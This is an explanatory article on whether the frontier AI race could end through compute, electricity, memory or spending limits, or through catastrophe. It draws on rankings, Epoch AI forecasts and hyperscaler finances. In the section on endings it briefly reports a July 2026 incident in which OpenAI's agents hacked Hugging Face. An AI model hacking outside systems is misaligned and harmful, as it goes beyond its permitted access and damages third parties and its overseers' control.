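# Could the AI race end through a technical limit or a catastrophe?

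## What is the race between AI companies, and what would count as its end?

A few companies are competing to build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. These systems are large models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text, images and computer code. As of late 2026, they can write software, answer expert questions and work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A company that trains models at or near the highest current capability is called a frontier lab.

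AI companies are in a race when each goes faster than it otherwise would because rivals might get ahead, which is a narrower idea than commercial rivalry. People inside the frontier labs describe their own position this way. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. The signatories wrote that competitive pressure keeps any single lab from slowing down alone. The headline refers to a game in which two players would both do better by cooperating, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does.

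The heads of the labs say much the same. Sam Altman of OpenAI told reporters that pacing AI development was in everyone's interest. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still considered a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

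### The competitors and the distance between them

In December 2026, five American companies are at or near the front of the race. OpenAI has the newest frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*. Anthropic makes the Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Google DeepMind makes Gemini and released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Meta (Muse) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok) follow. The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. They release many of their models with open weights, which means they publish the numbers a model has learned so that anyone can download and run it. The American leaders mostly keep their models closed and sell access.

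Which company leads depends on the week and the measure used. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, GPT-6 Astra 57 and Meta's best model 50. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had passed them all by mid-November with 65.

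A steadier measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI. It combines each model's results on more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score, scaled so that GPT-5, released in August 2025, has 150. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both at 169, another OpenAI model at 168, and the best models from Google and from Anthropic's Fable line at 166. The top score has been rising by about 15 points a year, so the three-point gap between 169 and 166 amounts to roughly ten weeks of progress. Small differences deserve little weight, since Epoch refits the index as it adds tests. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, had earlier given Astra 166. The order also changes with the subject, with Astra leading in mathematics and Fable 5.1 in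 software engineering.

Leads have been short since GPT-4, which topped the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, Epoch AI counted 17 successive leading models, which stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks and a maximum of 98 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* described this as the lead changing hands 17 times, which is a slight overstatement because some models replaced others from the same company, as when OpenAI's o1 overtook o1-mini. Epoch also counts any higher score as a new lead, even if the difference is within the margin of error. Counting only statistically clear changes would give fewer and somewhat longer leads, though no other lead in the data comes close to GPT-4's.

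The lag of open-weight models is harder to measure. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, or 8 points, for January to May 2026. It used a lenient test that counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of resampled sets of the data. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months. Both estimates may be too low, because developers of open models seem to tune them harder to public tests and closed labs do not always release their best work. *How far behind are open models?* compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

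ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them closely. Chinese labs learn from the outputs of American models and copy methods that others have already proven. If this is right, the pace of Chinese progress depends partly on the pace of American progress.

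Amodei's own estimate fits these numbers. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that, in Part 2 of his essay, he describes the leading American labs as usually at most a few months apart, and usually no more than six months to a year ahead of Chinese developers. He has a stake in this estimate, since he was explaining why a six-week delay at his own company is a large sacrifice. Public rankings can also miss a lead. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, quotes Amodei's remark that Anthropic probably gave up much of "a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June 2026.

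### How companies make and measure a model

The race depends on compute, the computing power that a company uses to train or run a model. It is measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as a multiplication. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train. Its speculative figure for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, is 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, about 24 times as much. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* listed the computing power of newly sold AI chips as doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5 times a year.

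Training starts with pre-training, usually the largest stage. The model tries to predict each next piece of an enormous body of text and other data, and the training program adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, to improve the predictions. Companies schedule these runs in advance, and Anthropic has postponed its next one by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its makers intend).

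Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts tasks such as fixing a program or solving an equation, and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. RL is the main method behind "reasoning" models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer. The top ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI notes that this speedup roughly coincides with the spread of reasoning models and RL. The timing does not prove that RL caused it.

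Inference means running a finished model. It matters more each year because agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves with software tools, use far more of it than chatbots do. Epoch estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6 times in a year, while raw compute had grown 2.6 times.

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. In a rough comparison based on Epoch's tables, DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, took about a fifth of GPT-4's training compute and scores about 20 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Some of that improvement came from what other developers had worked out between the two models, which DeepSeek could draw on.

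Test scores are a poor guide to how much work a model can take over, so the evaluator METR uses the time horizon. This is the length of task, timed by how long skilled people need, that a model completes with a stated reliability, often 50%. At that reliability, a two-hour horizon means that the model succeeds at half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, not that it runs for two hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a related figure for real work in the company's own AI research, where agents' estimated success on tasks of two to four human hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. This is not a METR horizon, because OpenAI estimated both the task lengths and the successes itself. METR has trouble with measurement too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities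 "are getting harder to measure".

### Where the gains come from

Capability grows with compute, data and better methods. A method that needs half the compute has the same effect as twice the chips, so a developer's *effective compute* is C × A, where C is compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. ChinaTalk points out that each step up in capability multiplies the compute needed. In the simplest model, capability rises with the logarithm of C × A, so steady progress requires effective compute to grow by the same factor every year.

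Suppose a lab's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with chip sales, and better methods halve the compute needed for a given result each year (a made-up figure). Effective compute then grows fivefold a year. If the lab's compute stopped growing, better methods would still double effective compute each year. Assuming capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, it would keep rising at about 43% of its old pace.

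If compute stopped growing, AI progress would probably lose more than the gains from compute, because the inputs depend on each other. Researchers find new methods by running experiments, and Epoch AI reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to serving users or final training runs. New methods would therefore come more slowly too. Extra compute also helps only while there is enough useful data to use it on, either text for pre-training or tasks for RL. Recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more, would speed progress up. If RSI became strong enough, the supply of new methods would no longer depend on the number of human researchers.

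### Six things that "the end" could mean

A plateau is a lasting fall in the rate of capability gain to near zero. A slowdown is a lower rate that is still positive. A hard limit, meaning a constraint that more money or effort cannot remove within the period in question, could produce a plateau. A shortage that money can fix in two years is not a hard limit over a decade, but it may be one for a company that has to train its next model this winter. One hard limit may not be enough to cause a plateau. In the example above, the lab's compute had stopped growing, but its progress only slowed.

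| Ending | What it looks like | What could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stops | New models are no better than old ones | Hard limits on compute or data, at a time when new methods also dry up |
| Progress slows | Gains continue at a lower rate | One input runs short; investors spend less; each gain costs more |
| Competitors drop out | Fewer companies train frontier models | Costs outgrow revenue; a takeover; a ruinous accident |
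| The competition moves to another goal | Companies compete on price, products or special uses | Customers stop paying extra for capability; progress stalls |
| One competitor wins | One company or country has a lead that nobody can close | Strong RSI; control of chips; backing from a state |
| Agreement or law holds everyone back | All developers work under a common limit | A disaster or public pressure; legislation; a treaty |

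Only some of these would end a race in the sense of companies going faster out of fear of each other. A slowdown may leave that pressure unchanged, because rivals can push just as hard for small gains as for large ones. Companies dropping out may not reduce it either. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, and few companies can match that growth for long, but two survivors may race as hard as five. The commentator Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks only OpenAI and Anthropic are still at the frontier, although Google's releases since he wrote make that harder to maintain.

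Some of the competition has already moved to another goal, low prices. Meta, for example, sells a model for repetitive tasks at $0.10 per million input tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). Epoch AI observes that short leads push companies either to keep improving their models or to excel at something else, such as fitting them into customers' other software. The same company can do both, so a price war over cheap models need not slow the race to build the most capable ones.

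Romero quotes Donald Trump rejecting a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The record so far offers little support for the idea that anyone will win. The median stay at the top has been seven weeks, which is too short to count as winning, and the leader's progress helps its followers move faster. The case for a winner depends on recursive self-improvement (RSI), which might let a lead of a few months grow instead of shrink. Anthropic does only a limited version of it, and Amodei says that today's AI cannot yet build its successor without people.

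Unlike all of these, a legal limit could slow every competitor without removing any. Amodei wants Congress to make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. That would limit their pace, but they could keep competing.

Catastrophe has no row of its own because it is a cause that could lead to several of the endings. A disaster might bring on a law or a treaty, bankrupt the company responsible, or wreck the factories and power supplies that compute depends on. A warning shot, meaning a harmful or alarming AI event short of global catastrophe, might also move people to act. The obvious candidate is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some training afterward. But a pause is temporary, and if chips pile up while it lasts, developers can restart with more compute than they had before.

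## Could the supply of chips and electricity stop the growth of computing power?

*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a forecast by Epoch AI and EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. No physical quantity can keep growing that fast for long. The effect on the race depends on whether chips or electricity run short soon enough to hold the competitors back, and whether growth would then stop or only slow.

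Epoch AI's August 2024 report *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which later forecasts build on, concluded that a developer could probably carry out a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP by 2030. That is about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, and roughly what continued growth of 4x a year would produce. Epoch AI expected electricity to run short first and chips second. It left open whether anyone would pay for such a run, which would need a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

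### From a shortage to a largest training run

For each input, the researchers estimated how much would exist in 2030, how much of it one company could devote to a single run, and how many FLOP that share would allow in two to nine months. Their ranges are 80% intervals, so they see a one-in-five chance that the true figure falls outside the range.

American data centres had a peak power capacity of about 40 gigawatts (GW) in 2024; one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. If capacity grows by 15% a year, in line with utilities' forecasts, it would reach about 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary computing would use some 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied company might have a third of the AI capacity and use 80% of its share for training when a big run starts, or about 8 GW spread over several sites.

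Chip supply is more complicated because an AI chip needs three scarce things: a processor, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. A factory etches the processor onto a silicon wafer. HBM consists of stacks of memory that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Advanced packaging joins processor and memory on a thin silicon layer dense with wiring. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does this for Nvidia's chips by a process called CoWoS. Epoch AI judged in 2024 that packaging and memory were the bottlenecks and that output of AI processors would grow by 30% to 100% a year. It counted the result in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total speed.

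The "latency wall" is a limit on how fast training can run. A training program processes its data in batches and updates the model after each one, so each batch has to wait for the one before it. Within a batch, the calculation passes through the model's layers one after another, forwards and then backwards, and the chips exchange results at every layer. Adding chips speeds up the arithmetic but doesn't shorten the time spent waiting for these exchanges.

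In the study's example, a model with 700 trillion weights would train on about 1.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> tokens, by the common rule of 20 tokens per weight. At 60 million tokens per batch, that is about 230 million batches. To finish in nine months, each batch can take only a tenth of a second, which is enough time for about 850 layers if every layer takes at least 120 microseconds. The run would use 6 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP, and a larger model could not finish in time. Larger batches raise this limit, but very large clusters lower it because messages between servers are slower than messages within one.

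| Constraint | What one developer could have by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10<sup>28</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
| Electricity across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Chip production | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10<sup>29</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Latency | Up to nine months of running time | 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>32</sup> |

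The study also covers training data, whose supply was the most uncertain. Electricity is the only physical input with a range that extends well below the headline figure. If the low end of that range, 2 × 10<sup>28</sup>, is right, the largest runs would fall behind the 4x trend around the end of 2028.

### What a run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would need

An H100 can perform 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision operations a second. In a real training run it manages about 40% of that, or 8 × 10<sup>14</sup>, because it spends much of its time waiting for data or for other chips. Over six months, or about 1.6 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, one chip therefore performs roughly 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. A training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would need about 16 million chips, which matches Epoch AI's figure.

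Each H100 needs about 1,700 watts once cooling, networking and the rest of the server are included, so 16 million of them would need 27 GW, more than the roughly 20 GW that all American data centres drew on average in 2023. But this run would use newer chips. Epoch's researchers expected the chips of 2030 to do four times as much work per watt, which brings the figure down to about 7 GW. Their own estimate was 6 GW because they assumed a run of about seven months.

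A longer training run needs fewer chips and less power. Stretching the same run to 300 days would cut the need to about 10 million H100 equivalents and 4 GW. Companies in a race are reluctant to do that, because a model that trains for a year may be out of date when it is finished. An earlier Epoch paper, which EPRI cites, put the longest sensible run at 14 to 15 months, because a rival who started later with better chips and methods would overtake a longer one. Most recent large runs have taken closer to 100 days. Competition therefore raises peak power demand, since each developer wants its result sooner.

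### How the forecast has held up

The compute used in the largest known training runs has kept to the trend so far, growing about 3.9-fold a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Grok 4 in July 2025. In June 2026, Grok 4 still had the most compute in Epoch's model data at *Power & grid demand*, followed by GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. This is weak evidence of a stall, because Grok 4 was well ahead of the trend when it came out, and the trend line only caught up with it in spring 2026. Companies also publish little about their newest runs. OpenAI chose to make GPT-5 with about a sixth of GPT-4.5's compute, but that decision was about the value of larger runs and isn't evidence about whether chips or power were available.

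Later forecasts of electricity demand are somewhat higher than the 2024 study's. EPRI calculates the growth in power demand by dividing the growth in training compute by the growth in run length and in efficiency. With compute growing 4x a year, run length 1.26x and efficiency 1.4x, power demand grows 4 / (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3x a year. EPRI expects run lengths to grow more slowly from now on, which raises its forecast to between 2.2x and 2.9x a year. The largest run would then draw 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, extends the past trend of 2.1x a year and gets about 10 GW. Neither forecast shows that anyone can supply the power. EPRI left supply limits out of its model, and *AI in 2030* acknowledges that runs beyond a few gigawatts may be impossible to organise by 2030.

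Construction has gone quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists three sites with more than 800 megawatts of computing equipment in operation in November: New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, with 1,037 megawatts; xAI's Colossus 2, with 946; and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, with 824. San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. Training runs are also getting 10% to 20% longer each year, so training compute can grow 3.6-fold to 3.9-fold a year, close to the old rate.

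If Anthropic used the whole New Carlisle site for one training run for six months, with chips only as efficient as H100s, the run would total about 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. That is about 20 times the compute used to train Grok 4, and more than the 4x trend requires before the middle of 2028. So the size of the largest site does not limit the largest training run in 2026, though companies may still prefer to use the capacity to serve customers.

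There is still a long way to go, and plans slip. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reported that Meta's Prometheus site would grow from 319 megawatts to more than 1,360 by late 2026. In early November it was not among Epoch's top three, so it had less than 824 megawatts of computing equipment running. The two figures may not count quite the same thing, but cooling and other overheads usually add only 10% to 30%, too little to close the gap. Quartz (2026) put the planned capacity of all OpenAI's Stargate sites together at about 7 gigawatts, towards a target of 10.

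### Grid connections and local opposition

Data centres can be built faster than the grid can expand. The largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Long-distance transmission lines typically take about ten years. Epoch AI found that in 2024, new power plants in the United States were waiting about five years on average for a grid connection, and transformers took up to two years to arrive. New data centres have so far avoided these delays by using spare grid capacity or generating their own power. But the same study quotes an expert who thought the country had little spare capacity left, so the delays may be a bigger problem towards 2030 than they have been in 2026.

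It is hard to tell how much of the queue to connect to the grid will be built. In 2024, power projects with a total capacity of 1,480 GW were waiting to connect, more than the capacity of all existing American power plants, but developers eventually withdraw most such projects. Some data center developers now also request electricity without firm plans to build, for what GlobeSt calls "phantom data centers". Utilities cannot easily tell which requests are real, and may build too much or too little.

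AI developers can solve part of the electricity problem by paying for new power plants. A gas or solar plant takes less than two years to build, not counting permits, and the United States added a net 250 GW of gas capacity between 2000 and 2010. Epoch AI estimated that in 2030, electricity would cost about 40% as much as the chips even if AI developers paid for all the power plants they needed. That is a large expense, but not a prohibitive one for a company already buying the chips.

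Opposition is harder to overcome with money. Two utilities challenged Amazon's deal to take 960 megawatts directly from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, arguing that Amazon would avoid paying its share of grid costs. Public commissions oversee what American utilities charge, which limits how far a data centre can outbid other customers. In Memphis, xAI's first cluster accounted for 5% of the local utility's peak demand, and the company ran gas generators while it waited for more grid power. EPRI cites a press report of a lawsuit over the generators' permits.

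Disputes like these delay particular sites, and a company that loses one can build elsewhere. It can also split a training run between sites. Google has already trained Gemini models in data centres in different metropolitan areas, and EPRI describes clusters linked over 15 to 50 miles. Longer distances look feasible too. A fibre loop of 11,000 km would add about a tenth of a second to each update of the model, which still allows runs far above 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. Carrying enough data between sites is the larger obstacle, but Epoch AI expected the necessary cables to cost little compared with the chips. Local opposition could hold back the whole industry only if it spread to most of the places with spare power or led to restrictive national laws.

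### Memory is the tightest supply in 2026

Chip production has grown faster than Epoch's researchers assumed, at least in packaging. TSMC could package about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023, and the market researcher TrendForce projected 120,000 to 130,000 by the end of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*. At that rate, capacity would more than double every year, slightly above the top of the study's range.

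Even so, demand for packaging has exceeded supply. Epoch AI found that in 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM, but only about 12% of its most advanced processors. AI companies can therefore get more processors by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops for factory space, but they can't get more packaging this way because they already use nearly all of it.

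By 2026 the shortage had moved from packaging to memory. TrendForce expected the gap between supply and demand for packaging to shrink from about 20% to about 10% over the year, according to the industry newsletter techsoda. Its article *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* places the main constraint in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Memory makers can convert ordinary production lines to HBM, but *Masters of the Supply Chain*, by the consultancy Creative Strategies, estimates that one wafer of HBM takes the factory capacity of three wafers of ordinary server memory. Buyers of phones and computers are already paying higher memory prices as a result.

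upcurious, in *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?*, a personal newsletter, gives a useful yardstick. One gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 170,000 wafers of memory and 55,000 of advanced processors. On those figures, a 10 GW cluster would need 1.7 million memory wafers and 550,000 processor wafers, and the latter is a quarter of what TSMC's two most advanced production lines made in a year in early 2024. The American memory maker Micron expects supply to stay tight beyond 2026, because it lacks the cleanrooms (dust-free factory halls) to put new machines in.

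The order in the 2024 study was probably wrong for these years. According to gentic.news, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called chip production the "binding constraint" on new AI computing power in a 2026 report and expected electricity to become the longer-term limit. A year or two earlier, Microsoft's chief executive had said he had chips he could not plug in. The bottleneck has moved from packaging to power to memory within about two years, with some overlap. None of these shortages has yet stopped the growth of total computing power, but each has led to higher prices and rationing until factories or power plants caught up.

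### The physical limits of silicon

Every operation on a chip uses energy, because its transistors must move electric charge to switch on and off. An H100 running at full speed uses about 0.35 trillionths of a joule per low-precision operation. For decades, chipmakers reduced this energy use mainly by shrinking the transistors. Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors needed proportionally less power, a pattern called Dennard scaling. It broke down when engineers could no longer lower the voltage without current leaking through the transistors.

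Computers are still becoming more energy-efficient, but more slowly than before. According to EPRI, the work they did per unit of energy doubled every 1.57 years from 1950 to 2000, and has doubled every 2.6 years since then. The energy efficiency of AI chips has improved by 26% to 40% a year, depending on the chips included.

In 2023, Ho and colleagues estimated that processors of the present kind could become 50 to 1,000 times more efficient, with a median estimate of 200. Using the low figure of 50, EPRI calculated that chips would reach the limit in 10 years if efficiency improved by 50% a year, or in 15 years at 30%, which puts the strict limit between about 2035 and 2040 at the earliest. With the median of 200 and growth of 30%, it would arrive in the mid-2040s. Progress could slow well before the limit, as it has in the past.

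Efficiency gains outside the chip run out sooner. The rest of the server roughly doubles a chip's power use, so removing that overhead would save at most half. In the best data centres, eliminating cooling and other building loads would save only 9% to 20%. Training runs reach 30% to 40% of the chips' theoretical speed, so using the chips perfectly would speed up training about 2.5x. Low-precision arithmetic is another one-time gain, and it is already included in the calculation above.

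Compute could keep growing after chips reach the silicon limit, but the growth would take more electricity. By EPRI's relation, compute growing 4x a year requires power to grow 2.3x a year while chips improve, and 3.2x a year once they stop improving. More electricity would not remove the latency wall. If runs reached 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP in 2030 and kept growing 4x a year, they would hit that wall between about 2032 and 2035. Engineers could delay this with faster links between chips, larger batches or models with fewer layers.

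### Losing Taiwan's factories

A war or a blockade could cut the supply of new AI chips within weeks. TSMC makes the advanced processors for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and most of its leading factories and packaging are in Taiwan. It makes far fewer advanced chips in Arizona. Buying from another chip designer would not help much because, as Epoch AI pointed out, the designers all depend on the same few manufacturers, chiefly TSMC and the South Korean memory makers SK Hynix and Samsung. Korean memory might keep arriving after a Taiwanese shutdown, but it would be of little use without processors. Epoch's range for chip production accounts for uncertainty about how fast packaging and memory will grow, but not for a sudden loss of factories.

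If the supply of new chips stopped, the chips already in data centres would keep working. But Epoch AI estimated in a 2025 report that total AI computing power has been growing about 2.3-fold a year, and at that rate more than half of it is less than a year old. Once the chips in transit had arrived, the total would level off, then shrink as old chips failed. New factories need specialised machines and staff, and take years to build and bring up to full output, so the lack of new chips would be a hard limit on computing power for those years.

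The largest training runs could keep growing for a while, since each uses only a small share of the world's chips. In 2025 that share was about 2.5% while a run was in progress. The 2024 study estimated that the best-supplied company could put about 26% of the world's chips into one run, roughly ten times as much. That is enough for about 20 more months of growth at 4x a year. But the company would have to take the chips from its customers and from the experiments that produce new methods, which would slow progress elsewhere. After those 20 months, gains would depend on better algorithms.

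A conflict over Taiwan would also set the United States against China, and most of the competitors are based in those two countries. The conflict could stop the growth of compute while increasing the pressure to race.

### What would stop growth and what would slow it

Some slowing is likely even if nothing goes wrong. If the largest run grows 4x a year while the world's AI computing power grows 2.3x, the run's share of the total rises about 1.7-fold each year. Starting from 2.5% in 2025, it would reach 26% around the end of 2029. After that, no company could make its runs grow much faster than the world's supply of chips, so growth in training compute would fall from 4x towards 2.3x a year. If capability rises with the logarithm of compute, the contribution from larger runs would fall by about 40%.

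Electricity sets a later limit. If the largest run needed 10 GW in 2030 and that need grew 2.1x a year, it would take all of America's 1,300 GW of generating capacity by about 2037. EPRI concludes that growth of 4x a year must slow "almost certainly by the 2030s", unless the economy changes drastically. Shortages of power, packaging and memory would slow growth gradually, because a company that cannot get enough this year can usually get more in two to five years. Of the constraints here, only the loss of Taiwan's factories could stop the growth of computing power outright before 2030.

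Until then, shortages mainly affect who can compete. Creative Strategies estimates that Nvidia has secured about 650,000 packaging wafers, roughly half of the 2026 total, and designers of rival chips must share the rest. Developers that signed contracts for chips and power years ahead can keep growing while latecomers wait, so shortages can reduce the number of competitors without slowing the leaders.

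## How long can spending on computing power keep rising, and what happens when it slows?

Growth in computing power would probably slow around 2030 even if chips and electricity stayed plentiful, because spending cannot keep multiplying. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet pay for much of the world's AI hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from such companies, which analysts call hyperscalers.

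Capital spending, or capex, is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as servers and buildings. Tom's Hardware, using figures from the Financial Times, put the four companies' capex at $410 billion in 2025 and their plans for 2026 at about $725 billion, an increase of 77%. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the plans at $720 billion to $740 billion as of the end of October and expects a total of about $1 trillion in 2027.

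### Why the growth cannot last

If spending of $725 billion grew by 77% a year, it would reach $1.3 trillion in 2027, $2.3 trillion in 2028 and $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts $1 trillion at about 3% of American output. At that ratio, spending in 2029 would equal about 12% of the present US economy, and one more year of growth would take it above 20%.

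Forecasters already expect slower growth. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reported that Bank of America expects spending of $1.16 trillion in 2027, up about 60%. These totals only roughly measure AI spending, since they include Amazon's warehouses and leave out other large buyers of chips.

Compute grows faster than spending because AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If spending grows 70% a year, it buys about 1.7 × 1.3, or 2.2, times as much new compute each year. To buy four times as much each year, spending would have to triple annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $29 trillion in 2030, nearly all of current annual US output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy.

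The leading labs' compute, like that of their largest training runs, has grown faster than the industry's by taking up a larger share of it. OpenAI's data-centre capacity rose from 0.2 GW in 2023 to 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025. Because its chips also improved, its compute grew about fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share were 20% and their compute grew fourfold a year while the world's tripled, they would hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five, leaving little room to keep growing faster than the industry.

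The world's computing power would keep growing after that point, even if spending stopped rising. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute, 67 of them bought in the past year. If chips deliver 30% more compute per dollar each year, the same budget would add 87 units the next year and 113 the year after. Ignoring chips that wear out, the total would grow 1.9-fold, then 1.6-fold, and eventually by about 30% a year. This is why Epoch AI expects no "wall" in 2029, though it expects frontier labs to slow down, dominate the industry, or both.

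### The hyperscalers are running out of spare cash

For years the hyperscalers could pay for their data centres out of profits. The Next Web (2026) reported a July estimate by Epoch AI that their capital spending was growing by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by 23%. At those rates, capital spending would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, and their free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, would turn negative.

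Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had a combined free cash flow of minus $45.2 billion in that quarter, compared with plus $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, Finance.ua's Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting. Microsoft's positive free cash flow of $18.6 billion covered less than half of that shortfall.

| Company | Capex plan for 2026, as of January | Capex plan for 2026, as of October | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
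|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Companies are borrowing to cover the gap. In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds, and LaC News24 reports that Goldman Sachs expects another $400 billion of debt in 2027.

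Shareholders have started to object to the spending. Alphabet's shares fell about 13% on 29 October, after it reported its second quarter of negative free cash flow. But Mint's *Alphabet shares drop 13.5%, set for biggest 1-day drop* also mentions a $1.4 billion shortfall in advertising revenue, so AI spending was not the only reason. Alphabet still plans to raise capital spending significantly in 2027. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion, but it did so because suppliers delivered capacity late.

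### Do the labs earn enough to justify the spending?

The best argument for continued spending is that the labs' revenue is growing even faster. Anthropic's revenue figures are more reliable than OpenAI's because they come from the prospectus it filed with the American securities regulator before it sold shares to the public. OpenAI has published no such accounts, and most of its figures are "run rates", which multiply a recent month's revenue by 12 and so exceed what a growing company has earned in the past year.

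| Company and period | Revenue | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | $41 million | Prospectus |
| Anthropic, 2024 | $386 million | Prospectus |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | Prospectus |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | Prospectus |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | Amended prospectus |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | $20 billion run rate | Forecast by its chief executive |
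| OpenAI, February 2026 | over $25 billion run rate | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | over $40 billion run rate | Press report |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | nearly $70 billion run rate | Press report from unnamed sources |

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives the Anthropic figures up to mid-2026, and Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) gives the last OpenAI figure. A rise of $30 billion in six weeks would be extraordinary, and the figures in the two reports may measure different things.

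Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 47% above the second quarter's, which implies about $11.5 billion for the second quarter and $4.8 billion for the first. Quarterly growth fell from about 140% to 47%. If revenue kept growing 47% a quarter for a year, it would still rise 4.7-fold, faster than the hyperscalers' spending is growing.

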